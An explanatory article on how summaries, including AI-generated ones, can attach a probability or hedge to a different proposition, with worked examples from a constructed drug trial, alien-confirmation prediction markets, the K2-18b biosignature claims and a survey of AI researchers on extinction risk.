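# How AI summaries change what a probability or a hedge refers to

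## What a probability claim says and what a summary can change

A probability is a number from 0 to 1, often written as a percentage, that expresses how likely a proposition is to be true. A proposition is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the drug lowers blood pressure in this group", and it usually specifies who, when and under what circumstances. The number is useless unless the reader knows which proposition it refers to. A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "may", "suggests" or "possibly", that limits a writer's commitment to a particular claim. Scientific papers, medical reports and official risk assessments contain many probabilities and hedges, but many readers only ever see a shortened version, such as an abstract, a press release, a news story or, increasingly, an AI summary.

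If a summary keeps a source's probability but leaves out words that helped define the proposition, it attaches that probability to a different claim. "Proposition drift" is a descriptive label, not an established term, for a change between source and summary in the proposition that a probability or hedge is about. Most researchers in the area write instead about certainty distortion (a claim sounds more or less certain after a rewrite), exaggeration, or overgeneralisation (the summary's claim is broader in scope than the source's). Each of these terms covers some cases of proposition drift, along with many other changes.

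The AI systems that write summaries are large language models, neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe how they generate text in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*. The user supplies a prompt, here the source document and a request to summarise it. The model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats these steps until the summary is complete. Instruction tuning, which is extra training on instructions paired with suitable responses, makes the model good at carrying out such requests. The model's probabilities are about which token comes next, not about whether a drug works. Because the model composes new sentences token by token, the procedure itself does not ensure that a figure from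 the source keeps the conditions the source gave for it.

### The parts of a probability claim

The following sentence is constructed and comes from no actual trial:

> The trial's statisticians estimate a 70% probability that, if patients take every dose, adults over 60 on the new drug will reach an average blood pressure at least 10 points below a placebo group's within twelve weeks.

The number is 70%, and the condition is that patients take every dose. The population is adults over 60, the comparison group is the people on a placebo, and the time frame is twelve weeks. The trial's statisticians made the estimate. The population, comparison group and time frame are part of the proposition, because changing any of them changes what would have to happen for it to come true.

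Write A for the whole proposition about blood pressure in the over-60s, C for the condition and p for the number. The source then has the form P(A|C) = p, which reads "the probability of A given C is p". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the usual definition of such a conditional probability:

P(A|C) = P(A and C) / P(C), provided that P(C) is greater than 0.

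If a source gives the probability of A under condition C as P(A | C) = p, a summary that has drifted keeps the number p but has the form P(B) = p, where B is a different proposition or A without the condition.

*Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019), written for the European Food Safety Authority, lists eight forms in which an assessment may express uncertainty, including a precise probability, an approximate probability, a full probability distribution and a description in words. An assessment may also comment on the evidence behind its estimate. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) separates direct uncertainty, which concerns the fact or number itself, from indirect uncertainty, which concerns the quality of the underlying knowledge. If a source gives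 the chance that a drug works as "70%, on the strength of one small trial", it expresses both. A summary that shortens this to "the drug probably does not work" turns a remark about the evidence into an estimate about the drug.

Whose estimate it is matters, even if that looks like the most dispensable part of the claim. As Tversky and Kahneman note in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), people with different knowledge may properly give the same event different probabilities, so no single value is correct for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three concepts of probability: how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim, how confident a particular person is, and a physical tendency, such as a radium atom's tendency to decay. The phrase "the statisticians put at 70%" reports somebody's confidence, whereas "there is a 70% probability" could mean any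 of the three, and a reader may well take it for a property of the drug.

Some sentences leave parts out before anyone summarises them. The standard example is "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow", which Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) use in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* to show that one number can have several meanings. Meteorologists mean that on 30% of days with weather conditions like today's, at least a minimum amount of rain falls the next day. A listener can also take the words to mean that it will rain for 30% of the time, or over 30% of the region. On the meteorologists' reading it may well stay dry, whereas on the other two rain is certain and only its duration or location is in doubt. The forecast leaves out the reference class, which is the set of cases the percentage refers to.

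The same paper describes a psychiatrist who warned patients that Prozac, an antidepressant, brought a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one. Many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. Because doctor and patient had the same number in mind, nothing in the conversation revealed the misunderstanding.

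One remedy is to record the parts of a claim separately. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) proposes this for the notes that AI agents store about earlier conversations, with one field each for the claim, its source, its certainty and the date at which it held. The format is meant to prevent "factwashing", in which a rewrite keeps a claim but removes whatever made it checkable. It has no field for a condition or a comparison group, so those would have to be stated in the claim itself.

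### Three errors, one part at a time

A summary can get a probability claim wrong in three ways. It can change the number, make the wording firmer or weaker, or keep the number and the strength of the wording but change the proposition they apply to. The table changes the constructed sentence in one place at a time. Its last column compares the 70% with the probability that the same statisticians would have to give the new claim on the same evidence.

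| Part changed | Constructed summary | What becomes of the 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "… put at 80% the probability that …" | Wrong figure, right proposition |
| Wording | "The statisticians are confident that …" | A phrase of uncertain strength replaces it |
| Size of the effect | "… below that of a placebo group" | Correct or too low |
| Time frame, longer | "… within a year …" | Correct or too low |
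| Time frame, shorter | "… within four weeks …" | Correct or too high |
| Condition | "if patients take every dose" is missing | Could be off in either direction |
| Comparison group | "… an average blood pressure at least 10 points lower" | Could be off in either direction |
| Population | "adults" replaces "adults over 60" | Could be off in either direction |
| Holder | "There is a 70% probability that …" | Same figure, but no one to hold to it |

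In the row on the comparison group, the shortened sentence still seems complete. Most readers will take "at least 10 points lower" to mean lower than before treatment, without noticing that they have supplied the comparison themselves, but the source compares the drug with the placebo. If blood pressure falls by 15 points in both groups, the summary's claim comes true and the source's does not. If it rises by 12 points on the placebo and by 1 on the drug, only the source's claim comes true.

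A summary that drops the holder leaves A, C and p unchanged, so it does not strictly change the proposition, but the loss is related. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a classification of errors in summaries of conversations, uses the term "viewpoint distortion" for presenting as fact what someone merely said.

If a summary drops a condition but keeps the probability, the figure can be too high or too low. For example, the probability of rolling a 1 on a fair die, given that the roll is odd, is 1/3. Without that condition, it is 1/6, so a summary that kept 1/3 would be too high. The probability of rolling a 2, given an odd roll, is 0. Without the condition, it is also 1/6, so a summary that kept 0 would be too low.

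### Which way an error runs

Some rows in the table do have a direction, and it follows from a single rule. One statement entails another if it is impossible for the first to be true and the second false; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* defines a deductively valid argument in the same way. If the over-60s reach the target within twelve weeks, they have necessarily reached it within a year. The twelve-week claim entails the one-year claim. The rule is:

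If A entails B, then P(B) ≥ P(A).

Tversky and Kahneman call this the extension rule and describe it as the simplest qualitative law of probability. When A entails B, B is true whenever A is true, and it may also be true without A. These two cases are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to give P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A). The last term cannot be negative, so P(B) is at least as large as P(A).

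Suppose the statisticians give a 70% probability that patients reach the target within twelve weeks, and a 9% probability that they first reach it between then and the end of the year. The probability for the whole year is 79%, so a summary that reads "70% within a year" is too low. "At least 70% within a year" is correct, and it follows from the twelve-week figure alone. When a summary replaces a claim of probability p with one that is true in more circumstances, the new claim's probability is at least p but may not be exactly p. Conversely, "within four weeks" entails "within twelve weeks", so its probability is at most 70%, and a summary that keeps the bare figure overstates it.

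Adding detail to a claim, like shortening its deadline, can lower its probability but never raise it. A proposition with an extra clause entails the same proposition without it, so P(A and B) can never exceed P(B). This is the conjunction rule. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, Linda is an outspoken former philosophy student. She cannot be more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, however well the feminism fits her description. If a summary makes a forecast more vivid by adding a cause or a consequence but keeps the original probability, that probability is too high for the new claim.

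The rule applies only to probabilities that one person or group assigns from the same body of evidence, so it does not limit how the statisticians' probabilities may differ from a rival team's. The condition must also stay the same. The rule holds for P(A|C) and P(B|C), but it can fail for P(A|C) and P(B), as the die example shows.

The word "broader" can also mislead here, because it has two opposite senses. "Within a year" is broader than "within twelve weeks" because more outcomes would make it true, so it is more probable. "In every adult age group" is broader than "in adults over 60" because it covers more people, but it asserts more, so it is less probable. Overgeneralisation usually involves the second sense. A generic sentence, which describes a whole category without giving a quantity, leaves unclear which sense applies. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization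 of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives the example "children like sweets", which may refer to some, most or all children. Suppose a summary gives "a 70% probability that the drug lowers blood pressure in adults", with the rest of the constructed sentence unchanged. If a reader takes "in adults" to mean "in every adult age group", the figure is probably too high and cannot be too low. If the reader takes it to mean "in at least one adult age group", the figure cannot be too high. If the reader takes it to mean an average over all adults, neither the original claim nor the new one entails the other, so the rule does not apply.

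### Hedges

Hedges contain no number, which makes it harder to tell a change in a claim's strength from a change in the proposition. The linguist George Lakoff brought the term into linguistics in the early 1970s for words that make things "fuzzier or less fuzzy". Linguists have since stretched it to cover almost anything that softens a claim, according to the introduction to *Hedging*, a collection on the website of Viadrina, a German university. Any part of speech can serve as a hedge in the right context, so no list of hedges can be complete.

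Prince, Frader and Bosk, who studied how physicians talk to each other, distinguished two kinds of hedge, approximators and shields. An approximator changes the content of a claim. For example, "his feet were sort of blue" can be true when "his feet were blue" is false. A shield, as in "I think his feet were blue", only weakens the speaker's commitment to the claim. A summary that drops an approximator therefore changes the proposition, while dropping a shield only makes the speaker seem more committed to it.

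Critics have objected, with some justification, that the division works better in theory than in actual language use. In the invented sentence "the drug may cause dizziness", "may" could be a shield, if nobody knows yet whether the drug ever causes dizziness. It could also mean that the drug certainly causes dizziness in some people. If a summary drops "may", it becomes too confident on the first reading, and on the second it changes "some patients" into something like "patients in general".

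Research on certainty distortion focuses on how strongly claims are stated. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) assign a level of certainty to the propositions in a text and subtract the original's certainty from the rewrite's. They compare "evidence to suggest that X may cause Y" with a flat conclusion that X causes Y, which they say has the same meaning but no uncertainty. Changing "X is linked to Y" to "X causes Y", however, alters the proposition, whether or not it sounds more certain. And if a summary moves "70%" from claim A to claim B, the expressed certainty may not change, so the measured difference could be zero.

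A summary can also keep a hedge but attach it to a different claim. *When Less is More* (2026) illustrates such shifts of scope with the sentence "The dwarves are funny, except maybe Thorin." Here "maybe" applies only to the exception, and the writer has no doubt that the other dwarves are funny. The constructed rewrite "Maybe the dwarves are funny, except Thorin" keeps every word but wrongly casts doubt on whether the other dwarves are funny.

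### Faithfulness, truth and invention

Drift is a mismatch between a summary and its source. A summary that matches its source is called faithful, whether or not the source is correct. Suppose the statisticians made an arithmetic error and should have arrived at 40% instead of 70%. A summary that repeats the 70% with every condition in place is faithful but misleading about the drug, while one that prints 40% by mistake is unfaithful but happens to be right. Peters and Chin-Yee therefore compare summaries with the source text and do not assess whether the source's own generalisations were warranted. This standard makes sense for readers who asked for a summary rather than a second opinion on the source.

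The kind of unfaithful content that has attracted the most attention is invention, or hallucination. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes extrinsic hallucinations, which add material that the source does not contain, from intrinsic ones, which misrepresent material that it does contain. Its example is a news article about the selection of a candidate for mayor of London. One system's summary made an intrinsic error by referring to "former London mayor Sadiq Khan", when the article mentioned the office but introduced Khan only as the likely main rival. Another system made an extrinsic addition, that the election was in 2016, which was correct but not in the article.

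Researchers disagree about whether true additions of that kind count as faults. Maynez and colleagues accept them if they improve the summary, and *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) checks additions against outside knowledge to separate legitimate ones from hallucinations. The question hardly arises for drift, which is closest to intrinsic hallucination and often consists only of omission, so there is no added fact to check. *When Less is More* similarly distinguishes "semantic drift" (fluent, on-topic compression that distorts how the parts of the source relate) from cases where the model's stored knowledge overwrites the source.

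A summary can be faithful even when it makes a claim that its source does not state. "At least 70% within a year" does not appear in the constructed source, but the source entails it, as long as the summary keeps the condition about doses. Many automatic tests of summaries also rely on entailment, which is a stricter standard than resemblance. "70% within a year" looks more like the original sentence than "at least 70% within a year" does, but only the version with "at least" follows from the original.

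## When being confirmed or detected becomes existing

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events. A contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so traders and journalists usually read a price of 16 cents as a probability of 16%. The exchange must be able to check by a fixed date whether the event happened. It cannot check whether aliens exist, but it can check whether an official has announced that they do. In 2025 and 2026, the exchanges Polymarket and Kalshi offered contracts on such an announcement, and some coverage reported the prices as the odds that aliens exist.

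### Markets on an official statement

The contracts on Polymarket's *US Confirms That Aliens Exist?* pay out if the US president, a cabinet member, one of the Joint Chiefs of Staff or any federal agency "definitively states that extraterrestrial life or technology exists" by the deadline. The word "confirms" in the title implies that aliens do exist, but the rule requires only a definitive statement, so a mistaken or dishonest announcement would also meet it. The rule also covers any form of extraterrestrial life, so an announcement of microbes on Mars by NASA, a federal agency, would seem to be enough.

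The contract for 2025 had almost the same rule, which Accrue's *Will the US confirm that aliens exist in 2025?* reproduces. In October 2025, Benzinga's *Aliens Are More Likely Than $200,000 Bitcoin In 2025, Polymarket Odds Say* compared the contract's price with that of a Bitcoin contract. The article first states the proposition correctly, saying that traders put 6% on the United States confirming extraterrestrial life that year and 5% on Bitcoin reaching $200,000. The next sentence says the market believes "an alien sighting is slightly more plausible" than the rise in Bitcoin. The headline mentions only "aliens". The article thus applies the same 6% to the claims that an official will confirm extraterrestrial life, that someone will see aliens, and that aliens exist.

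Later coverage was no more consistent. Humphries (2026), in *Strangest Prediction Markets in 2026*, says readers can bet on whether newly released government files "will contain definitive proof of alien life". If he means the confirmation contract, he has applied "definitive" to the evidence, while the contract applies it to an official's statement. DeFi Rate's guide for traders, *Will Trump Confirm Aliens Exist Before 2027?*, correctly explains that a No bet is a bet that nobody in the executive branch will make the statement on the record, which is a much easier bet than one against aliens. Yet one of its subheadings contains the question of whether aliens exist and the answer that "traders are betting on it".

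Market prices for confirmation that aliens exist can't be read as probabilities that they exist. In June 2026, Robinhood's *Will the U.S. confirm that aliens exist* listed 11% for confirmation before 2027, 21% before 2028 and 31% before January 20, 2029. The figures rise because a later deadline allows more time for confirmation. Whether aliens exist doesn't depend on the deadline, so at most one of the three numbers could be the probability that they do. Polymarket's contract for June 30, 2026 settled at No, which does not establish that there are no aliens.

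### From the price to the aliens

Let E be the proposition that extraterrestrial life or technology exists, and let T be the deadline. Write c for the probability that an official makes the required statement by T if E is true, and f for the probability that an official makes it if E is false. These are the only two ways for the contract to pay, so their probabilities add up:

P(confirmed by T) = P(E)c + (1 − P(E))f

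At one point in 2026, DeFi Rate gave an average price of 16% across the two exchanges. One trader might think the universe is so large that it almost certainly contains other life, but that officials have little to announce. She sets the probability that such life exists, P(E), at 0.9, the chance of an announcement if it does, c, at 0.17, and the chance of an announcement if it doesn't, f, at 0.07. This gives 0.153 + 0.007 = 0.16. Another trader might doubt that there is life elsewhere, but expect this government to announce it if there is, and quite possibly even if there isn't. He sets P(E) at 0.1, c at 0.7 and f at 0.1, and gets 0.07 + 0.09 = 0.16, more than half of which comes from the chance of a false announcement. Both traders arrive at the same price, although her probability that alien life exists is nine times his.

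Solving the formula for P(E) shows what a reader would need to know in order to get from the price to the aliens:

P(E) = (price − f) / (c − f), provided that c and f differ.

The market gives the price but not c or f. If officials never make the statement falsely, f is 0 and P(E) is the price divided by c, so the probability of aliens is at least 16%. It is exactly 16% only if c is 1, meaning that officials are certain to announce aliens before the deadline if they exist. Hardly anyone would assume that about life anywhere in the universe.

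News can also move the price without changing anybody's mind about E. In February 2026 President Trump said he would direct agencies to release their files on unidentified flying objects, but he did not claim that aliens exist. Kalshi's price rose from 17.3% to 28.4%, according to DeFi Rate. The first trader above could explain the whole rise by raising c from about 0.18 to 0.31 and leaving P(E) and f unchanged. A summary that reported the move as "the odds of aliens have jumped" would present a change in expectations about the government as news about whether aliens exist.

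The chance that the World Health Organization (WHO) will make a declaration can similarly be mistaken for the chance of an outbreak. After an outbreak of hantavirus on a cruise ship in May 2026, a Polymarket contract on WHO declaring a hantavirus pandemic that year was priced at 19%. The price had fallen to 5% by June 1, when Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* appeared. A Kalshi contract on a different declaration, a "public-health emergency of international concern", stood at 7%. Neither figure was the chance of an outbreak, which had already happened. WHO's *Hantavirus outbreak linked to cruise ship travel, Multi-locations* (2026) lists 13 cases and three deaths by July 2 and reports that the outbreak was contained.

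The same formula applies if E is "hantavirus spreads widely around the world". The WHO might hesitate to declare an emergency during a real pandemic, or declare one over a threat that then fades. But unlike a president announcing aliens, the WHO creates the official status it declares. "A 7% chance of a hantavirus emergency" is therefore accurate for readers who know the technical term but wrong for those who picture crowded hospitals. Richard Borghesi, a finance researcher, warned in the Scientific American article that a price may reflect little more than "the way a contract happens to be written".

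### Three sigma on K2-18b

People also confuse an official's statement with a scientific detection. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Will the U.S. confirm that aliens exist before 2027?*, valued Kalshi's contract at 5% when it was trading at 18%. They thought traders had overlooked a "5-sigma scientific threshold" for a Yes, but the rule contains no such threshold. Sigma measures how far a result lies from what chance alone would typically produce, and scientists use it to report detections.

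The best-known recent claim about possible alien life concerns K2-18b, a planet 124 light years away. When it passes in front of its star, gases in its atmosphere absorb particular wavelengths of the starlight. In *New Constraints on DMS and DMDS in the Atmosphere of K2-18 b*, Madhusudhan, Constantinou and colleagues (2025) used the James Webb Space Telescope to measure this absorption in the mid-infrared and reported three-sigma evidence for dimethyl sulfide (DMS), dimethyl disulfide (DMDS) or both. On Earth, marine plankton and bacteria make these gases. The paper calls for more observations and for work on how the gases might form without life.

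The meaning of the three-sigma figure changed as it was reported to the public. In the University of Cambridge's *Strongest hints yet of biological activity outside the solar system*, the press office explained it as "a 0.3% probability that they occurred by chance", where "they" are the observations. In Ghosh's *Scientists find 'strongest evidence yet' of life on distant planet*, Madhusudhan told the BBC that there was still a 0.3% chance of a statistical fluke, and Ghosh also gave the result as "three sigma, or 99.7%". ZME Science's *Have scientists really found signs of alien life on K2-18b* completed the change by reporting "roughly a 99.7% probability that the signal is real".

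Varsity's *Cambridge researchers find ‘strongest evidence yet’ of life on distant exoplanet* also attaches "approximately a 99.7% certainty" to DMS alone. The three-sigma result was for the presence of at least one of two gases, DMS and DMDS, and DMS alone can't be more probable than that. In the Cambridge team's model with both gases, the data favoured including DMS at only one sigma, because DMDS could account for most of the same absorption.

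### Why 0.3% is not the chance of a fluke

Three sigma corresponds to a p-value of about 0.3%. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. If H is a hypothesis, such as "the gas is there", and D is a result, a p-value has the form P(D|not H), while the chance that the result is a fluke has the form P(not H|D). Swapping the two sides of a conditional probability can change it greatly. For example, nearly everyone born in Florence speaks Italian, but few Italian speakers were born in Florence.

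Ghosh's article shows the swap clearly when it gives an earlier one-sigma hint of the gas as "68%". Noise alone produces a deviation of one sigma or more about a third of the time, so such a result is very weak evidence. Someone who thought the gas very unlikely beforehand should not become 68% sure that it is there.

The missing ingredient is how probable H was before the observation, which statisticians call the prior. Bayes' rule combines it with the other two quantities:

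P(H|D) = P(D|H)P(H) / [P(D|H)P(H) + P(D|not H)P(not H)]

Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of planets like this one have a detectable amount of the gas, and that an observation has a 50% chance of reaching three sigma when the gas is there (the power of the test). If astronomers observe 100,000 such planets, 1,000 have the gas, and 500 of those give a three-sigma result. Of the 99,000 without it, 0.3% also do so by chance, which makes 297 false alarms. The gas is therefore present in 500 of the 797 three-sigma results, or about 63%. The chance that a three-sigma result is a fluke is 37%, more than a hundred times the 0.3% in the press release.

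| Probability of the gas beforehand | Probability after a three-sigma result |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 10% | 95% |
| 50% | 99.4% |
| 67% | 99.7% |

With the same power and false-alarm rate, "99.7% probability that the signal is real" is correct only for someone who already thought the gas was about twice as likely to be present as absent.

Coverage of the Higgs boson had the same problem in 2012. Two experiments at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, had each found a new particle at about five sigma. If there were no such particle, chance would produce a signal that strong about once in 3.5 million attempts. The statistician David Spiegelhalter pointed out at the time that some news outlets reported this figure as the chance that the particle did not exist. The prior made less difference there, since five sigma is far stronger evidence and physicists had good theoretical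 reasons to expect the particle. But the figure still applied only to whether there was a signal. Physicists took until March 2013 to establish from the particle's behaviour that it was a Higgs boson.

### From a signal to a molecule

For K2-18b, even 63% is too high, because the calculation counts every result of three sigma or more, including overwhelming ones, and a result that only just reaches three sigma is weaker evidence. The Cambridge paper reports the strength of its evidence as a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under one model than under another. Its main analysis gives a factor of about 45 in favour of a model with the two gases over a model with neither, and variants of that analysis give factors from about 17 to 68. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the new odds. A prior of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, so a factor of 45 leads to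 odds of 45 to 99, or a probability of 31%.

The paper's sigmas seem to have been converted from the Bayes factors listed beside them. The pairs fit a conversion that Benneke and Seager introduced to the field in *How to Distinguish between Cloudy Mini-Neptunes and Water/Volatile-Dominated Super-Earths* (2013). Their table equates a Bayes factor of 21 with a p-value of 0.003 and with three sigma, to help colleagues who were used to sigmas. So the 0.3% in the press release seems to have begun as a comparison of two models, which was converted to a sigma, then to a p-value, and finally described as the chance of a fluke.

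Several astronomers want to end the first conversion, from Bayes factors to sigmas. Kipping and Benneke (2025), in *Exoplaneteers Keep Overestimating Sigma Significances*, argue that it inflates claims and that researchers should simply report Bayes factors. Benneke himself helped to start the practice. Thorngren, Sing and Mukherjee (2025), in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Significance*, call the conversion invalid. In one of their cases it gives 3.67 sigma, equivalent to a p-value of about 0.02%, whereas the standard Bayesian calculation gives the simpler model a probability of 0.44%.

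A p-value accounts only for chance, but a fault in the instrument or another gas with similar absorption can also produce the same signal. Other teams have raised both possibilities for K2-18b. If such causes gave three-sigma results on a further 1% of the planets without the gas, the 63% in the worked example would fall to 28%.

Luque, Piaulet-Ghorayeb and colleagues (2025), in *Insufficient evidence for DMS and DMDS in the atmosphere of K2-18 b*, combined the mid-infrared data with earlier near-infrared observations. Using the Cambridge team's processed data, they found that adding the two gases made the model slightly worse. With their own processing, the Bayes factor in favour of the gases was about 10 to 16, far below the roughly 150 they regard as standard for claiming a molecule. Ethane, a simple hydrocarbon that can form without life, fitted the data equally well. They estimated,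 with a wide margin of error, that reaching three sigma would take about 25 more mid-infrared observations, and the telescope typically has four opportunities a year. The Cambridge press release had suggested that 16 to 24 more hours of observation, or three or four passes of the planet, might be enough for five sigma.

Stevenson, Lustig-Yaeger and colleagues (2025), in *K2-18b Does Not Meet The Standards of Evidence For Life*, looked for problems with the instrument. They could reproduce the published spectrum when they grouped neighbouring wavelengths as the Cambridge team had. When they shifted or resized the groups, the spectrum changed, which should not happen with a real absorption feature. With their preferred grouping, 87.5% of their analyses did not favour DMS or DMDS. They concluded that the mid-infrared signal was noise. A summary could easily misreport their percentage too. It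 is a share of analyses of the same data, so reporting it as an 87.5% probability that the gases are absent would repeat the original mistake in the opposite direction.

None of this shows that the gases are absent. *A Homogeneous Survey of JWST MIRI Transmission Spectra of 10 Exoplanets* (2026) tested many molecules against five versions of the K2-18b spectrum. In one set of spectra, 19 molecules reached a Bayes factor of about 7 or more, a sign that it is hard to distinguish between molecules with these data. But DMS was one of only three that reached that level in all five versions, and ethane did not reach it in any. *Organosulfur Chemistry on sub-Neptunes* (2026) describes the statistical evidence as "highly disputed", which is fair and includes no percentage that a summary could attach to the wrong claim.

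### From a molecule to life

Catherine Heymans, Scotland's Astronomer Royal, told the BBC that even a five-sigma detection of the gas would leave its origin open. Stevenson and colleagues note that other researchers have found DMS in a comet and in the gas between the stars, where living things are unlikely to have made it. *Three outstanding physical questions for K2-18 b and other temperate sub-Neptunes* (2026) also points to proposed chemical routes to DMS that need no organisms.

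The further step has a probability of its own:

P(life made the gas | data) = P(gas | data) × P(life made the gas | gas and data)

If the first factor is 63% and the second is, for illustration, 20%, their product is about 13%. Raising the first factor to 99.7% raises the product only to about 20%, because better evidence that the gas exists is not, by itself, evidence of its origin. Stevenson and colleagues apply a framework from the astrobiology community that separates five questions: whether the signal is authentic, what produced it, whether something other than life could be the source, whether life would plausibly make it in that environment, and whether independent evidence agrees. A sigma value is relevant to only part of the first question.

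The same care applies to Madhusudhan's remark in the press release that an ocean "teeming with life" is the scenario that "best fits the data". How well a scenario fits depends on how probable the data would be if the scenario were true. A scenario can fit better than its rivals and still be improbable if it was improbable enough before the data were considered.

Researchers do not appear to have measured how often AI summaries turn "confirmed" or "detected" into "exists". The cases above come from news outlets, a press office and websites for traders, and show only that the change occurs in published text. It would be easy to test this for the markets by giving a model a contract's rule and price, asking for a one-sentence summary, and checking whether the percentage refers to an official statement or to the existence of aliens. For detections, the choice of source would matter more, because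 a model could reproduce the Cambridge press release's explanation of three sigma exactly and pass a test of faithfulness, yet leave readers mistakenly believing that the chance of a fluke was 0.3%.

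## When a condition is left out

Suppose a forecaster says a new bridge has a 70% chance of opening by 2030 if parliament approves the money. A summary that reads "the bridge has a 70% chance of opening by 2030" applies the figure whether or not parliament approves the money, but the forecaster gave it only for the case where parliament does. P(opens by 2030 | money approved) = 0.7 has become P(opens by 2030) = 0.7. Readers of the summary can't tell that a condition is missing, because the number is unchanged and the sentence is complete.

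### The arithmetic of a missing "if"

Suppose the forecaster also thinks that parliament has a 40% chance of approving the money, and that the bridge has a 10% chance of opening on time without it, perhaps because a private investor steps in. The law of total probability adds up the two ways in which the bridge can open:

P(A) = P(A|C)P(C) + P(A|not C)P(not C) = 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.34

The 70% in the summary is about twice the forecaster's own probability that the bridge will open. Subtracting P(A) from P(A|C) gives the size of the error in general:

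P(A|C) − P(A) = P(not C) × [P(A|C) − P(A|not C)]

For the bridge, the error is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, the difference between 0.70 and 0.34. The error is large when the condition will probably fail and makes a big difference to the outcome. If parliament were 95% certain to approve the money, the error would shrink to three percentage points, and leaving out the "if" would matter little. For the same reason, a forecast doesn't need to mention conditions that are almost certain to hold, such as no meteorite hitting the bridge. Dropping a condition makes the figure too high when the condition favours the outcome, and too low when it works against it, as in "a 10% chance if parliament refuses".

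A summariser usually can't correct the figure, because many sources give P(A|C) without the other two probabilities. From the 70% and the 40% alone, a reader could work out that P(A) lies between 28% (if the bridge never opens without the money) and 88% (if it always does). With only the 70%, they could conclude almost nothing about P(A), so the summary has to state the condition alongside the figure.

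Leaving out the "if" also changes what would count against the forecaster. If parliament refuses the money and no bridge opens, the original forecast remains untested because its condition wasn't met. Anyone who read only the summary will think the forecaster gave a 70% chance to something that didn't happen.

### Conditions stated far from the figure

The bridge forecast states its condition in the same sentence as its number, but many conditions appear pages away from the numbers they apply to. A climate report may define a high-emissions scenario in its opening chapter and later refer to it only by an abbreviation at the top of a table. An economic forecast may state in an appendix that it assumes constant interest rates. The report of a medical trial may list the patients it excluded in its methods section, then mention only "participants" in its results. Someone who summarises the results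 section alone can get every sentence right and still leave out the exclusions. Software that splits a long document into passages and summarises each one separately can omit conditions in the same way.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey with a condition of this kind. In late 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues answered questions from AI Impacts, a research organisation. One question concerned "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that HLMI would be feasible by 2047. But respondents were asked to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so the forecast leaves out futures in which a war or a collapse in funding stops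 research.

The paper's abstract keeps this condition ("If science continues undisrupted"), but a summary could easily shorten the result to "AI researchers expect machines to outperform humans at everything by 2047". A similar survey question, about when machines could take over every occupation, didn't include the instruction, and its combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116. Grace and colleagues mention the instruction as one possible reason for the gap of about 70 years. They also suggest that respondents may have understood "tasks" and "occupations" differently, or that thinking about specific jobs first changed their answers. The survey can't separate these explanations.

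### Four questions about extinction

The survey's best-known result, a 5% figure for human extinction, comes from four differently worded questions. Almost all respondents answered one that required them to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist" and estimate how good or bad its long-run impact on humanity would be. They did this by dividing 100% among several kinds of impact, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

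Each respondent also received one of three further questions at random, none of which assumed HLMI. All three began "What probability do you put on" and had the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or the time frame.

| Wording of the question | Assumes HLMI? | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
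| Overall impact of HLMI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | Yes | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| "future AI advances causing" extinction or disempowerment | No | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" extinction or disempowerment | No | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "future AI advances causing" extinction or disempowerment "within the next 100 years" | No | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

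Only the HLMI question has the form P(A|C). The condition makes little difference to someone who thinks HLMI is almost certain to exist one day. But someone who answered 5%, thought HLMI had only a 20% chance of ever existing, and saw no such danger without it would put the unconditional probability at 1%.

The medians for the other questions show why a figure should be reported with the exact wording of its question. If humans lose control of AI systems and die out as a result, then advances in AI have caused human extinction. By the extension rule, nobody should give the loss-of-control version a higher probability than the general one. Yet the median was 10% for the loss-of-control version and 5% for the general one, as in the 2022 survey. Each respondent saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. But random assignment should have made the groups similar, so mentioning loss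 of control probably raised the answers.

### From a median answer to "there's a 5% chance"

A median of 5% means that at least half the respondents gave 5% or more and at least half gave 5% or less. If five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%, their median is 5%, their mean is about 17%, and 40% of them give a probability of at least 10%. If the most worried researcher answered 90% instead, the median would still be 5%. A forecaster might use the median or the mean of the original answers as a combined estimate, but would have to justify the choice, since the mean is more than three times the median.

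In January 2024, Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* made the median seem like an opinion the researchers shared. Its opening sentence attributed to the survey "a 5% chance that AI will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". The sentence combines the 5% from one question with the loss of control from another, which had a median of 10%. It also leaves out disempowerment.

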